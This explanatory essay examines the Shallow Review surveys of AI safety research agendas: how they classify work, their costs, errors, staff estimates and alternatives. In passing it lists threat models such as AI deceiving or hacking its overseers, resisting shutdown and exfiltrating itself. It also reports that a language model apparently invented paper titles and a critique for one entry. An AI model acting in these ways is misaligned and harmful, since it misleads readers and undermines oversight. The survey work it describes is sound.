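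The 2025 edition would cost roughly $14,000 at the 2024 rate, assuming two hours for each of its 70 entries, or 140 hours in total. That is between the prices of Leech's middle and top versions, although the 2025 edition has more than twice as many links as the 2024 one.

But the 140 hours cover only the time spent on entries. They probably leave out most of the year spent collecting links, as well as the software and the manual pass. Two thousand links at a minute each, for example, would add about 33 hours. They probably also leave out the company profiles, the editing of an 80-page draft and an editorial that grew to 6,000 words. The total also excludes work by people outside the team. Ozzie Gooen and QURI made the website, and Arb Research asked 60 people to read the draft. If half of those readers had each spent an hour on it, they would have added 30 hours of specialists' time, worth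 another $3,000 at $100 an hour.

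## How do the reviews sort the research?

The reviewers sorted the field by research agenda rather than by organisation, researcher or paper, because this suits the way they expected people to use the list. In *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety*, Leech imagined a reader who has just come across a surprising new idea and wants to know who else is working on it. A list of organisations wouldn't help this reader much, because those people may be spread across companies, universities and charities. A list of several hundred papers would contain the answer, but the reader would have to sort through the papers to find it.

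### Agendas of very different kinds

An agenda can be defined by shared methods, shared aims or shared people, so the entries describe very different things. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* gives one entry, in the same layout, to both the agenda with the smallest staffing estimate and the one with the largest. The smallest is half a full-time worker, for an attempt to define mathematically the boundary between an agent and its surroundings, and the largest is more than 1,000, for iterative alignment.

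The reviewers had trouble describing iterative alignment, which they called a "non-agenda". Nobody leads it, so they had to write a theory of change for it themselves, which they marked as "imputed". The theory is a list of assumptions, for example that dangerous abilities are harder to produce than alignment, and that a model would struggle to deceive people at its first attempt. Someone would need to believe most of these to think the work is enough, but many of the engineers who do it may never have considered them. The reviewers also chose the name themselves, replacing the older term "prosaic alignment" because they thought the people a review covers should be able to endorse what it calls them.

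A group with results but no stated plan is just as hard to classify. The 2024 edition has an entry for Andrew Gritsevskiy and three colleagues that lists a benchmark and a paper on hidden backdoors in models, but gives only question marks for the summary and the theory of change. Researchers who are still working out what the problem is have no agenda and may have no publications to link to, so the reviewers have nowhere to put them. One reader of the 2023 edition thought most of the work that would eventually matter was being done under other names, such as control theory, and that people would recognise the connection later. If so, a list of agendas will leave that work out until they do.

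It is also hard to tell where one agenda ends and another begins. In 2023 Leech had an entry on testing whether a set of precautions would stop a model that was secretly trying to do harm. A reader suggested adding the use of filters, classifiers and human checks on an untrusted model while people use it, and Leech gave this its own entry. A commenter from Redwood Research, where much of this work began, then said that they considered the tests and the precautions a single methodology. Another commenter replied that it had two very different uses: finding out whether a model is safe and making it safer to use. The 2025 edition still has two entries but divides the work differently, with one for control and another for safeguards such as classifiers and monitors.

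Shallow Review's methods page describes the 2025 agendas as "less charisma-based" than before and more about types of solution. In 2024, for example, one entry was called "Timaeus: Developmental interpretability", after a research group that studies how structures form inside a model during training. The 2025 entry is called "Learning dynamics and developmental interpretability" and lists Timaeus among other names. This is better for newcomers because they can find other people working on the same thing, and the entry will still make sense if the group closes. Some agendas still depend on one person, such as brain-like AGI, where the 2025 entry names only Steve Byrnes.

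### Three sets of categories

Leech warned readers in 2023 that they probably wouldn't like how he divided the field. He and his collaborators have changed the categories in each edition since. The table shows the top-level headings, and headings in the same row correspond only roughly.

| 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Understand existing models | Understand existing models | White-box safety; Evals |
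| Control the thing | Control the thing | Black-box safety |
| None | Safety by design | Safety by construction |
| Make AI solve it | Make AI solve it | Make AI solve it |
| Theory | Theory | Theory; Multi-agent first |
| Labs with miscellaneous efforts | Miscellaneous | Labs |

"Make AI solve it" covers attempts to use AI to supervise other AI systems or do safety research. Another category is "Theory", which Leech noted in 2023 "used to be all we could do".

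None of the editions has a top-level heading for alignment. The 2024 reviewers explained that a lot of interpretability work is meant to help with alignment or control, so a separate alignment category would have overlapped with the others. They also cited Grietzer and Jha, who counted six meanings of the word, ranging from making an AI good at its given task to making sure that AI has good long-term effects on society.

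The 2024 reviewers wrote that "quite a lot of the juiciest work" had ended up under "Miscellaneous", which suggested to them that either their categories were wrong or a tree of headings and subheadings was the wrong way to sort the research. Most of the entries under "Miscellaneous" were organisations, including Google DeepMind, the Center for AI Safety and the British and American AI safety institutes. A simpler explanation is that organisations with several lines of work fit badly into any list of topics.

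Arb Research mostly fixed this in 2025 by giving the large companies their own section and sorting other organisations' work by subject. For example, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had a "Miscellaneous" entry in 2024. In 2025, two people named in that entry, Lee Sharkey and Lucius Bushnaq, appear under reverse engineering, and a third, Mikita Balesni, appears under chain of thought monitoring.

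The largest change in 2025 was to replace the headings "understand" and "control" with "white-box" and "black-box". Arb Research say only that they were adapting to shifts in the field, but judging by the earlier editions, the old division was also hard to use. Activation engineering, which changes a model's behaviour by changing the numbers inside it as it runs, can be used both to control a model and to test theories about how it works. In 2023 Leech listed it under both headings, with the same outputs. It is usually easier to tell whether researchers look inside a model, as they do in white-box work, than why they do it.

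But the new division has exceptions too. Arb Research put "steering" in the black-box section, although they define it as manipulating a model's internal representations or the probabilities of its next words. Their white-box section includes both white-box and black-box lie detectors. They admit that the white-box section "isn't very conceptually clean", and describe the part of the black-box section on model psychology as a collection of things people happen to be doing. They say that frameworks with a stronger theory behind them exist but are not useful for describing what people actually do.

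The other changes partly reflect growth. Evals had been a subsection of "Understand existing models", where the reviewers noted in 2024 that they were arguably not safety work themselves. By 2025 there were so many that the reviewers gave them their own section. Other work moved because the reviewers thought about it differently. Guaranteed-safe AI, which aims to build systems whose outputs come with a proof of safety, was under "Theory" in 2023, "Control the thing" in 2024 and "Safety by construction" in 2025. A newcomer will therefore learn little about whether a kind of research has grown by comparing the size of its category in two editions. Arb Research say that the 2025 categories are specific to that year and will need to change again.

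### davidad's list of problems

Since 2024 the reviewers have added three labels to many entries. One shows which problems the agenda would help with if it succeeded. The problems come from David Dalrymple, a researcher known as davidad, who expanded one of his tweets into a list of 13 in *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them* (davidad, 2023).

The list contains the problems davidad thought his own programme, Safeguarded AI, would have to overcome, so it is not a neutral survey of the field. Under each problem, he explained how the programme would solve it if the programme turned out to be feasible. For example, an AI with a goal has a reason to resist being switched off, so he proposed a timer that would shut it down on schedule instead of a button that it might try to disable. Because human values are hard to specify, he proposed specifying only the absence of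 a catastrophe and a few limited tasks, such as supplying clean water.

Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025), a page on the review's website, gives the number of agendas for each problem. It calls the problems "noncanonical" and says they belong to one view of the field.

| Problem | What it means | Agendas |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Value is fragile and hard to specify | A small mistake in stating what people value could be catastrophic | 24 |
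| 2. Corrigibility is anti-natural | An AI with a goal has reasons to resist correction or shutdown | 6 |
| 3. Pivotal processes require dangerous capabilities | Preventing an AI catastrophe may itself take a dangerous AI | 1 |
| 4. Goals misgeneralize out of distribution | A goal learned in training may lead to bad behaviour in new situations | 29 |
| 5. Instrumental convergence | AIs with different goals may all seek resources and self-preservation | 8 |
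| 6. Pivotal processes likely require incomprehensibly complex plans | People may be unable to check the plans that would prevent a catastrophe | 0 |
| 7. Superintelligence can fool human supervisors | It could deceive the people overseeing it | 26 |
| 8. Superintelligence can hack software supervisors | It could break the programs overseeing it | 13 |
| 9. Humans cannot be first-class parties to a superintelligent value handshake | People may be unable to negotiate with far more capable minds | 3 |
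| 10. Humanlike minds/goals are not necessarily safe | Humans do terrible things too (davidad's example is Stalin) | 3 |
| 11. Someone else will deploy unsafe superintelligence first | Competition may defeat one developer's caution | 3 |
| 12. A boxed AGI might exfiltrate itself | An AI in isolation could find a hidden way out | 8 |
| 13. Fair, sane pivotal processes | Whoever acts to prevent a catastrophe should treat everyone fairly | 4 |

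The counts add up to 128 labels for about 70 agendas, and problems 1, 4 and 7 account for 79 of the labels. Corrigibility may be badly neglected, but its count of 6 agendas, compared with 24 for specifying values, is weak evidence for this.

The counts measure agendas rather than people or money, so they depend on how finely the reviewers divided the work. Splitting one agenda into three can add two to a problem's count without anyone doing more research. Many agendas also have no problem label, including all the 2025 entries on iterative alignment, where most of the staff work. In 2024 the reviewers explained that iterative alignment is an implicit challenge to davidad's way of framing the problems. The 2025 entry on control has no label either, although the 2024 entry listed the danger of an AI escaping from isolation. If the website's counts use the labels in the entries, the count for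 that danger leaves out one of the main agendas that deal with it.

The count for problem 6 is probably zero because the 2024 reviewers left that problem out as largely outside their scope. They also warned that their labels for problems 3, 11 and 13 had large error bars.

A label can also make work seem more closely connected than it is. The 2024 entries labelled with corrigibility include mathematical work on AIs that accept being shut down, Apollo's tests for deception, and an attempt by the company Conjecture to build AI that partly imitates human reasoning. Some of the problems are broader than their names. When a reader asked davidad about people using AI propaganda to make humanity effectively insane, he replied that deliberate misuse of superintelligence came under problem 11.

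One of Alex Altair's corrections to his entry was to remove the label for problem 9. He said his research was meant to help people understand the problems so that they could avoid them, postpone them or solve them some other way. The reviewers replaced the label with his explanation. A newcomer can use the labels to find agendas that may bear on a problem, but should read the theory of change before deciding that they do.

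### Ngo's grid

The other two labels, target case (the assumed difficulty of alignment) and broad approach (the kind of work), come from Richard Ngo's *Defining alignment research* (2024). Ngo had a different purpose, which was to distinguish alignment research from capabilities research, which makes AI more powerful.

Ngo argued that nobody can do this reliably by looking at the effects of the research. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, makes the model more obedient but also better at carrying out tasks. Researchers also disagree about which effects are good, since someone who expects alignment to be very hard may think most existing work is useless or harmful. Ngo therefore looked at features of the research itself, valuing work on rare, severe misbehaviour over work on average performance, and work that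 explains how models think over work that only makes them function.

His second preference comes from the history of psychology. Behaviourists thought that scientists could study only what animals and people do, while cognitivists also studied what goes on in their minds. Ngo thinks most machine learning researchers today are like the behaviourists of the 1950s. He combined the two preferences in a grid:

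| | Average-case | Pessimistic-case | Worst-case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Scaling (making models bigger) | RLHF | Adversarial robustness (resisting attacks) |
| Behaviourist science | Optimisation science | Scalable oversight (helping people supervise very capable models) | AI control |
| Cognitivist science | Concept-based interpretability | Mechanistic interpretability | Agent foundations |

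Ngo defines alignment research as work near the bottom right and capabilities research as work near the top left. He acknowledges that the placement of each topic is subjective.

The 2024 reviewers adapted the grid by renaming the "average-case" column "optimistic-case" and redefining the columns by how difficult alignment turns out to be. In the optimistic case, a model's written reasoning reflects its real reasoning and its goals are short-sighted. In the worst case, models seek power, hide messages in ordinary text and interfere with their own training. The pessimistic case is anything in between. The reviewers also added a fourth row, maths and philosophy, for work that provides concepts for the other approaches.

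The reviewers labelled control "engineering / behavioural" and "worst-case" in both 2024 and 2025. It is worst-case because its researchers assume that a model is trying to get round its developers' precautions. It is engineering and behavioural because they watch what the model does and build procedures to catch it, without needing to know how it thinks. Ngo classifies control in almost the same way, under behaviourist science.

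Iterative alignment is harder to classify. It adjusts a model according to its outputs, which makes it engineering. The reviewers labelled it "optimistic-case" because its imputed theory of change assumes that things will mostly go smoothly, but Ngo put RLHF, one of its main methods, in the pessimistic column. They differ partly because Ngo sorts methods by the kind of misbehaviour they deal with, while the reviewers sort them by what the world would have to be like for the methods to be enough.

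The difference matters to anyone who reads Ngo's post to understand the labels. In his grid, average-case engineering is in the capabilities corner, so under the reviewers' labels iterative alignment would hardly seem to count as alignment research. The reviewers probably did not intend that judgement, since they avoid commenting on quality.

The reviews' labels are not entirely consistent. The reviewers labelled the learning-theoretic agenda "cognitive" in 2024, although it is largely mathematics and they had just added a row for mathematics. Sparse coding, a method for breaking a model's internal activity into recognisable concepts, went from "pessimistic" in 2024 to "average", which is Ngo's term, in 2025. A researcher on collective intelligence told the reviewers that his work was meant for every level of difficulty, and that coordination between people mattered more if alignment was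 hard, but the entry on that agenda still gives "optimistic" as its target case.

Other axes might work better. A reader of Ngo's post pointed out that "average" is unclear unless you say what you are averaging over, and suggested "robust" and "fragile" instead. A fragile method is good enough if developers can fail, fix the problem and try again, but they need a robust one if even a single failure would be unacceptable. This distinction would be easier to apply to an entry than the reviewers' target case, because it doesn't require guessing what the researchers believe.

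### Trees, tables and networks

In 2023 Leech aimed to put each piece of work in one category, though he made exceptions such as activation engineering. Arb Research kept the tree of categories in 2025 but let people and papers appear in several places. This makes them easier to find, but it also means some papers are counted more than once.

Many entries also have a "see also" line that points to related agendas, so the review already contains a rough network. A diagram of all the links among about 70 agendas would be hard to read, but the links are useful to someone who has found an entry that interests them. Shallow Review's methods page says richer structures "may be in the works".

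A table would be better for finding gaps. One reader of the 2024 edition asked for a one-screen summary, perhaps with davidad's problems along one side. A reader of the 2023 edition had already proposed a table with different axes. One axis was the level of the system: a single AI, a person working with an AI, a group of AIs, a society of people and AIs, or a company that builds AI. The other was when the work applies: during design, training or use, or over the longer period in which AI and society change each other. The reader thought almost all of the 20 cells were interesting and researchers had severely neglected some of them.

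Some entries fit this scheme well. Unlearning concerns a single AI during training, and control concerns an AI in use. But many of the 2025 agendas would fall into the cells for single systems, and the cells for society over the long term would contain a lot of governance, which the reviews leave out. Interpretability would also be hard to place because researchers can use the same tool to examine a model in training and to monitor it later. The scheme would therefore work better as a pair of extra labels than as a replacement for the headings. Arb Research do something similar with iterative alignment, which they divide into work before, during and after the main adjustments to a model.

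Another 2023 commenter thought a taxonomy had to follow either methods or theories of change, and leaned towards theories of change, with the same work listed wherever it was relevant. That would help a newcomer see why people do the work, but it would also require the reviewers to decide what each agenda is for, which they could only guess at for iterative alignment. The 2025 division into black-box and white-box is closer to sorting by methods, as are some other classifications. *technical ai safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* (2025), for example, sorts by research area, with some overlap.

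### Letting the texts sort themselves

All these schemes rely on someone's judgement about what belongs together. Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding AI alignment research*, tried instead to derive the categories from the texts. They collected a large body of writing on alignment and analysed the texts from its two main sources, the Alignment Forum (2,138 posts) and arXiv (707 papers).

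The researchers took the title and abstract of each text, or the opening paragraphs if a post had no abstract. A language model called SPECTER turned these into a list of 768 numbers, with similar lists for texts on similar subjects. The researchers grouped the texts using k-means, a standard method that divides items into a chosen number of groups so that each item is as close as possible to its group's average. They chose five groups, partly by checking how much each added group improved the fit.

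The method does not name the groups, so Kirchner and colleagues looked at who had published most in each and then checked their names for the groups against the commonest words:

- alignment foundations (988 texts), on basic concepts
- value alignment (670), on working out what people want
- tool alignment (593), on systems such as language models that turn an input into an output
- agent alignment (567), on systems that act in an environment
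- AI governance (383)

These sizes add up to 3,201, more than the 2,845 texts from the two sources, and the paper does not explain the difference.

There is some evidence that the groups are real. SPECTER's input did not include the researchers' names, yet different people dominated different groups. The groups also persisted when Kirchner and colleagues added newer papers that a program had selected as relevant. But the groups are far from neatly divided by researcher, since Stuart Armstrong is among the five most prolific authors in four of the five. The method may also have picked up differences in writing style. Theoretical work was mostly on the forum and applied work mostly on arXiv, and a forum post's opening paragraphs don't read much like an abstract.

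Five groups are too few for someone choosing what to work on. None of them is interpretability, even though Leech estimated that reverse engineering, one part of it, had about 80 full-time workers in 2023. More groups might have separated interpretability from the rest, and Kirchner and colleagues admit that their choice of five was partly subjective. They also warn that two texts with similar wording may not share a method or an agenda.

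This last limit would affect any attempt to build the reviews' categories automatically. Arb Research tried having an AI redraw the 2025 categories, and it went badly. They don't say why, so the failure is only weak evidence about what current models could do. They also report that automated clustering did not work well, which may refer to the same attempt. They were still considering more advanced methods, including some similar to those Kirchner and colleagues had used.

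Even a better model might not find a single correct category for some papers. *CRISP: Persistent Concept Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoders*, by Tomer Ashuach and colleagues, uses a tool from sparse coding to make a model forget things, so it could reasonably go under sparse coding, unlearning or both. Arb Research put it only under sparse coding, so readers won't find it in the entry on unlearning.

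## How accurate are the reviews, and what do they miss?

In the first edition, *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety*, Leech wrote that nobody, himself included, had read all of the material, and guessed that the post still contained more than ten inaccurate claims. He encouraged readers to point them out, and they reported about ten in the comments, not counting work he had left out. Most of these readers had checked only the entry on their own research, so the real number was probably a good deal higher.

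### Errors that readers reported

Leech estimated that the learning-theoretic agenda had 3 to 6 full-time workers. Someone working on the agenda replied that it had about 2, plus another major contributor, and that the review had left out two of its funders. The 2024 estimate was 3, which fits the correction.

The 2023 edition wrongly credited a researcher with an $86,000 grant from Lightspeed, which had rejected the application. Leech's collaborator Stag had seen the figure in a public list of recommendations. According to another comment, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose software Lightspeed was using, had probably posted the list too early. Lightspeed then told the researcher that there would be a grant after all, because the donor Jaan Tallinn had increased the amount he was giving through it, but the money had not yet arrived and the sum could change. Funding figures that the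 reviewers took from such lists may be recommended amounts rather than actual grants.

Some errors are in the lists of critiques, and these matter more to a newcomer than a wrong headcount. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* listed a comment by Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, as a critique of guaranteed-safe AI. A reader pointed out that Soares was explaining the plan and had written that he was "simply attempting to regurgitate the idea". The reader had copied this complaint from the comments on the 2023 edition, so the reviewers had apparently carried the mistake over. Neither complaint received a reply. Leech had also listed a post as a critique of mild optimisation (getting an AI to settle for a good enough result), but its author doubted that it was primarily a critique. Both mistakes are easy to make when working quickly through a long list of links, because a post that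 discusses an agenda may be criticising it, explaining it or both.

The comments contain several smaller corrections too:

| Edition | Mistake | Who reported it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Named MIRI as the funder of work that another fund had paid for | The researcher | A reply of thanks |
| 2023 | Got a researcher's name slightly wrong | The researcher | Leech fixed it and blamed his memory |
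| 2023 | Understated how many people were still reverse-engineering models by hand | A trainee who had worked alongside them | Leech added a note that the work was "alive and well" |
| 2023 | Took "prosaic alignment" to mean prosaic methods, when it meant aligning AI built by familiar methods | A reader | A footnote in the 2024 edition concedes the point |
| 2024 | Linked to a critique that its author seemed to have deleted | A reader | The entry now has "none found" |
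| 2024 | Gave the Center for AI Safety two rows in the spreadsheet, one under its initials | A reader | No reply |

These are mostly errors that somebody could spot at a glance. Finding out whether the reviewers have misjudged a piece of research is much harder. The 2023 edition highlighted a neglected result by Koen Holtman on building an AI that neither resists being switched off nor tries to bring it about. One reader asked for a summary of the 35-page paper. Another spent "a good hour or two" on its construction and concluded that it did not solve the problem, because one version of the agent would have a reason to press its own shutdown button. Holtman replied that he agreed with only some of the second reader's summary, and that this version had no such incentive. The second reader had spent about as long on one paper as the reviewers spent on a whole entry, and the question was still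 unresolved. Very few entries have been checked that closely.

### The invented papers

The most serious error is in the 2025 edition's entry on "neglected approaches", which describes the work of AE Studio, a consultancy that looks for promising alignment ideas that others have overlooked. Someone from AE Studio wrote in the comments that the titles of all three outputs were invented, including "Engineering Alignment: A Practical Framework for Prototyping 'Negative Tax' Solutions". The links led to real work by AE Studio, but that work had different titles. The entry also cited an invented critique, "The 'Alignment Bonus' is a Dangerous Mirage", with a dead link. The link's address contained "example-critique", which the commenter recognised as a language model's placeholder.

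The titles were plausible because they echoed the entry, whose theory of change is to look for "negative alignment taxes", meaning methods that make a model both safer and more capable. A reader who knew only the summary would have had no reason to doubt that a paper about negative taxes existed, or that a critic had called them a mirage.

Arb Research say they used language models only for simple tasks and watched the results closely. But those tasks included extracting each paper's details and, later, the final formatting, and either step could explain why the links were correct but the names were wrong. A model given the correct link and an empty space for the title could have made up a title instead of opening the page. Arb Research did not explain in the comments which step failed.

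Whatever the cause, nobody had checked this result closely. Opening any of the four links would have exposed the problem. The outside researchers who checked the draft were each meant to focus on their own specialty, and none of them may have looked at this entry.

Arb Research have since corrected it. The post now lists the three papers that AE Studio's commenter supplied, and the critiques line is blank. The website's page for the agenda, *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach*, has the same three papers and no critiques.

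The commenter did not know how many other entries had the same problem. No other reader reported invented titles in the comments, which is mildly reassuring, but only someone who knows the work would notice one. Nobody seems to have compared the entries with one another, either. The name "Matthew Shingle" appears a few lines above a paper by Matthew Shinkle. A paper on auditing agents has Sam Marks as its first author in one entry and Trenton Bricken in another. The funders' line for miscellaneous evals includes "N/A (as a discrete amount)", which looks left over from a question about sums of money that the 2025 edition no longer includes.

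People can also leave placeholders behind. In the 2024 edition, the critiques line for the US National Science Foundation's safety programme reads "zoop". Readers will recognise that this isn't a critique, but they might not notice when a language model has filled the line with plausible text.

An invented title with a working link does little harm, since anyone who follows the link will find the real paper. The invented critique was worse because it falsely implied that someone had argued against AE Studio's approach, and readers had no way to check.

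### Why the staff estimates are not a time series

The estimates for iterative alignment, the agenda with the most staff, appear to show a collapse:

| Edition | Estimated FTEs |
|---|---|
| 2023 | About 1,000 |
| 2024 | More than 1,000 |
| 2025 | More than 500, "in some sense" |

Arb Research estimates that the field grows by 20% a year, at which rate 1,000 people in 2023 would have become 1,440 by 2025. That doesn't strictly contradict "more than 500", which is a minimum. The lower minimum may mean only that the reviewers had become more cautious or had changed whom they counted.

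It is hard to decide whom to count as a safety researcher. Much of what the companies' teams do under the heading of safety is meant to make the models more useful. The 2024 reviewers had the same difficulty with OpenAI's Safety Systems team. They gave its size as "80" but noted that this included many people working on bad words and copyright violations. Counting such work as safety makes the total much larger.

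Part-time work also makes small groups hard to count. A member of a group that uses causal models to study agents told Leech that it had the equivalent of 4 to 8 full-time workers, depending on how he counted various PhD students' time. An outsider with an hour or two for the whole entry is unlikely to produce a more precise estimate.

Some estimates of the number of full-time workers are hard to reconcile with the rest of the entry. The 2024 review put a question mark for mild optimisation. The 2025 review estimated 10 to 50, but its entry lists only four outputs, three with Roland Pihlakas as first author and one by researchers at Google DeepMind. Ten people could be working on this full-time, some without publishing, but the entry gives no reason to think so.

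Adding the estimates up doesn't work either. For nineteen of the 2025 entries, excluding iterative alignment, the lower figures total 506 and the upper figures total at least 1,195. Some researchers also appear in more than one entry, such as Mary Phuong, who is named under both situational awareness and scheming. In principle, full-time equivalents would account for this by giving each agenda a fraction of her time, but the reviewers had no way of knowing the fractions.

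### An outside count

Stephen McAleese, who co-wrote the 2024 edition, counted the field by organisation instead of by agenda in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). This avoids counting a person once for every subject they work on. He looked at each organisation's team page, LinkedIn and publications, then made what he called an intuitive guess at its number of staff. He estimated 604 FTEs at 67 active technical organisations and another 500 in non-technical work such as policy and advocacy, which the reviews leave out on purpose.

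This makes it possible to check the reviews' estimates for particular organisations:

| Organisation | 2023 edition | 2024 edition | McAleese, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research (control only in the reviews) | 10? | 9 | 10 |
| Apollo Research | 14 | 10–50 | 19 |
| FAR | 10 | 25 | 15 |
| Timaeus | 10 | 10+? | 8 |
| EleutherAI (interpretability only in the reviews) | About 12, plus about 50 part-time volunteers | 6 | 5 |
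| David Krueger's group | 12 | 1–10 | 15 |
| Google DeepMind | About 40 | ? | 30 |
| Anthropic | 60? | 10–50 | 40 |

For most of the small organisations, the figures agree to within a factor of about two, which is good enough for a newcomer who wants to know whether a group has five people or fifty. McAleese had worked on one of the reviews and was guessing from much the same public information, so the agreement is weaker evidence than agreement with an outsider's figures would be.

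McAleese's count also has errors. He lists 15 people in Krueger's group at Cambridge, but the 2024 reviewers had already put that group in the graveyard and given Krueger a new entry at Mila, a research institute in Montreal. A reader also noticed that Apart Research was in the spreadsheet twice, with 10 people in one row and 40 in the other. McAleese said this was a mistake, and the table now lists Apart once, with 30 people.

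The totals differ far more than the figures for small organisations, mainly because of the large companies. McAleese counts 90 people at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta together. Arb Research's minimum for iterative alignment alone is more than five times that. McAleese told readers who were surprised by his low count for the companies that he included teams working full-time on advancing technical safety or interpretability. He conceded that many other employees might sometimes work on safety. On his definition, the field has about 600 people. Adding everyone Arb Research counts under iterative alignment would bring it to more than 1,100, if the two groups barely overlap.

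McAleese and the reviews also differ on which work counts as technical. McAleese lists the Center on Long-Term Risk as a non-technical organisation with 5 people, while the 2024 edition lists it as a technical agenda with 10 to 50. His spreadsheet omits AE Studio, which has 15 people in the 2025 edition, but includes 20 people at MATS, a training programme for new researchers.

McAleese was probably missing people even by his own definition. One reader noticed that he kept revising past years upwards. His 2022 count put fewer than 50 people in the technical field as of 2016, while his new count put more than 100. The reader inferred that he might be undercounting the present by 50–100%, which would make the true figure 900 to 1,200. McAleese replied that he had found more organisations, which supports the reader's argument. But he had also stopped assuming that organisations start with one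 person and grow, and now gave each its current staff for every year since it was founded. That change raises the past counts without showing that the present count is too low, so the undercount is real but probably smaller than the reader thought. On another forum, in the comments on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, a reader listed some missing organisations, and McAleese said he had never come across them.

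The same assumption distorts his growth rate. McAleese found that technical staff were growing by 21% a year, close to Arb Research's 20%. His method gives Google DeepMind 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year it was founded. A reader who remembered 2015 thought his figure of about 50 for that year was too high and would have guessed 30 at most, and McAleese agreed. Overcounting the early years makes later growth look slower than it was. Arb Research don't explain where their 20% came from, and if they took it from McAleese, it doesn't independently support his estimate.

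### Work that the reviews miss

The reviewers wrote in the 2024 edition that parts of AI safety had become mainstream, which made it hard to find everyone who doesn't post on the forums. Their example was a paper from a computational linguistics conference that cited only the large AI companies. Nobody could have found such a paper by following links from LessWrong. They warned that academic work was the most likely to be missing because much of it is unindexed and hard to discover.

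University groups account for about 130 of the 604 people in McAleese's spreadsheet, or a little over a fifth, which gives a rough idea of how much academic work there might be. That figure is probably too low, because he can count a professor's group only if he has heard of it, and he found some of his organisations using data from MATS, which belongs to the same community as the reviews.

The dispute over the National Science Foundation's grants shows how much definitions affect this gap. Leech thought Sharon Li was the only researcher in the programme's first 16 projects whose work was relevant to AGI. The reader who disagreed had a good argument. Open Philanthropy, a funder with a particular interest in AGI, was a partner in the programme, and its staff helped to evaluate the projects, so they would have been unlikely to choose many irrelevant ones.

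The 2024 entry on the programme lists only two names and two outputs, and estimates its staff at more than 10 FTEs. It also records $18 million in grants for 2024, the largest definite sum in that edition apart from Anthropic's $4 billion. McAleese counts 10 people in Li's group alone, so the reviewers' minimum for a nationwide programme is about the size of one professor's group. A newcomer who wanted to work with any of the programme's other academics would have to find them elsewhere.

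Posting on the forums doesn't guarantee a place either. The 2024 reviewers left out Steve Byrnes until he pointed out the omission, even though Leech had given Byrnes's research on the brain circuits behind social instincts its own entry in 2023 and had thanked him for his comments. A lack of public output can't have been a good reason to drop the entry, because the restored version lists two pieces of work from 2024 as well as the annual summary Byrnes had just posted.

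Byrnes was one person working full-time on one agenda, and the reviewers already knew him. If they could lose track of him, they have probably missed people they have never met, who are also less likely to read the post and complain. Another reader of the 2024 edition suggested adding the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative, a Japanese non-profit, but got no reply, and the post still doesn't include it. The reviewers may have considered it and decided it was irrelevant, but readers can't tell.

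Readers' suggestions sometimes improve later coverage. In 2023 a reader pointed out that Leech had missed self-other overlap, which tries to make a model represent itself and others in similar ways so that it is less likely to deceive them. The 2024 reviewers included it among AE Studio's outputs. It was also the subject of one of the real papers that lost their titles in 2025.

Chinese research is harder to measure. The Chinese academic work that Arb Research found is scattered among the subjects. For example, China's national science foundation is listed among the funders of tests for deception, and the entry on neglected approaches refers readers to a laboratory in Beijing. McAleese's technical spreadsheet lists one Chinese group, Yaodong Yang's at Peking University, with 10 people, less than 2% of his total. He relies on LinkedIn and publications he already knows about, which will miss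 most groups that work mainly in Chinese, so this figure is not a reliable estimate of China's share of the field. The reviews also miss these groups, so neither source can show how much is missing.

Private work sometimes becomes visible after a delay. In 2023 Leech noted that Apollo Research had an unpublished interpretability agenda. By 2024 the reviewers could describe it in a sentence, as a more careful way of breaking a network into components. The 2025 edition includes several papers on breaking networks down this way by Lucius Bushnaq and Lee Sharkey, both of whom the earlier editions list under Apollo. If these papers come from the same agenda, about two years passed between Leech's mention of it and papers a newcomer could read. Leech at least knew this agenda existed, but nobody can say how much private research the reviewers have never heard of.

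The reviews can also miss early-stage researchers, who may be willing to talk about their work but have nothing to link to. One commenter on the 2024 edition asked to be added to the spreadsheet. They were working without funding on the foundations of game theory and hoped eventually to build a superintelligence from simple code that people can read. They said the usual objection was that programming general intelligence by hand had already failed once. The reviewers might reasonably have doubted the project, but they would not have found it in an hour or two of searching.

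The reviews also miss some published criticism. The 2024 edition has "not found" or "none found" under critiques in about 20 entries. Some of these agendas were small or new, and perhaps nobody had criticised them. But at least one of these entries is wrong. The 2023 edition listed a critique by Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt of the agenda on predicting the behaviour of powerful AI with formal models. The 2024 edition summarised the agenda in almost the same way but listed its critiques as "none found". Readers looking for objections to an agenda may therefore find some in older editions that the newest one omits.

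## Which other surveys do a similar job?

Arb Research's methods page for Shallow Review links to 18 other reviews, lists and taxonomies, from directories of charities to long literature reviews. The main alternatives to the shallow reviews mostly answer different questions, so a newcomer may need more than one survey.

The biggest similar survey is the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which assesses what AI systems can do, what risks they pose and how to manage those risks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) sets out which research problems most need work. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist in Montreal, chaired the first and sat on the steering committee of the second. *Map of AI Safety v2* (Robertson, 2025) announced a new version of AISafety.com's map of organisations.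 Also in 2025, a postdoc at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley posted a taxonomy of research topics. Academics write surveys too, such as *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (2025), which covers the safety of large language models and the agents built from them.

| Survey | Who writes it | How they choose items | Who checks it | How often | Question it answers best |
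|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow review, 2025 | A small team, mostly not specialists | A search for one year's papers and posts | Ten friends, then an appeal to 50 researchers | Yearly | Who is working on this, and what have they published? |
| International AI Safety Report | More than 30 writers | Evidence on advanced AI and its emerging risks | A panel that governments nominated, senior advisers, companies and charities | Yearly since 2025 | What could go wrong, and how good is the evidence? |
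| Singapore Consensus | Three lead writers and a steering committee of 14 | Problems that participants broadly agree are important | More than 100 conference participants | Yearly since 2025 | What research does the world need? |
| Academic surveys | Usually specialists | Published papers on one subject | Referees, if a journal publishes it | Usually once | What methods exist, and how do they relate? |
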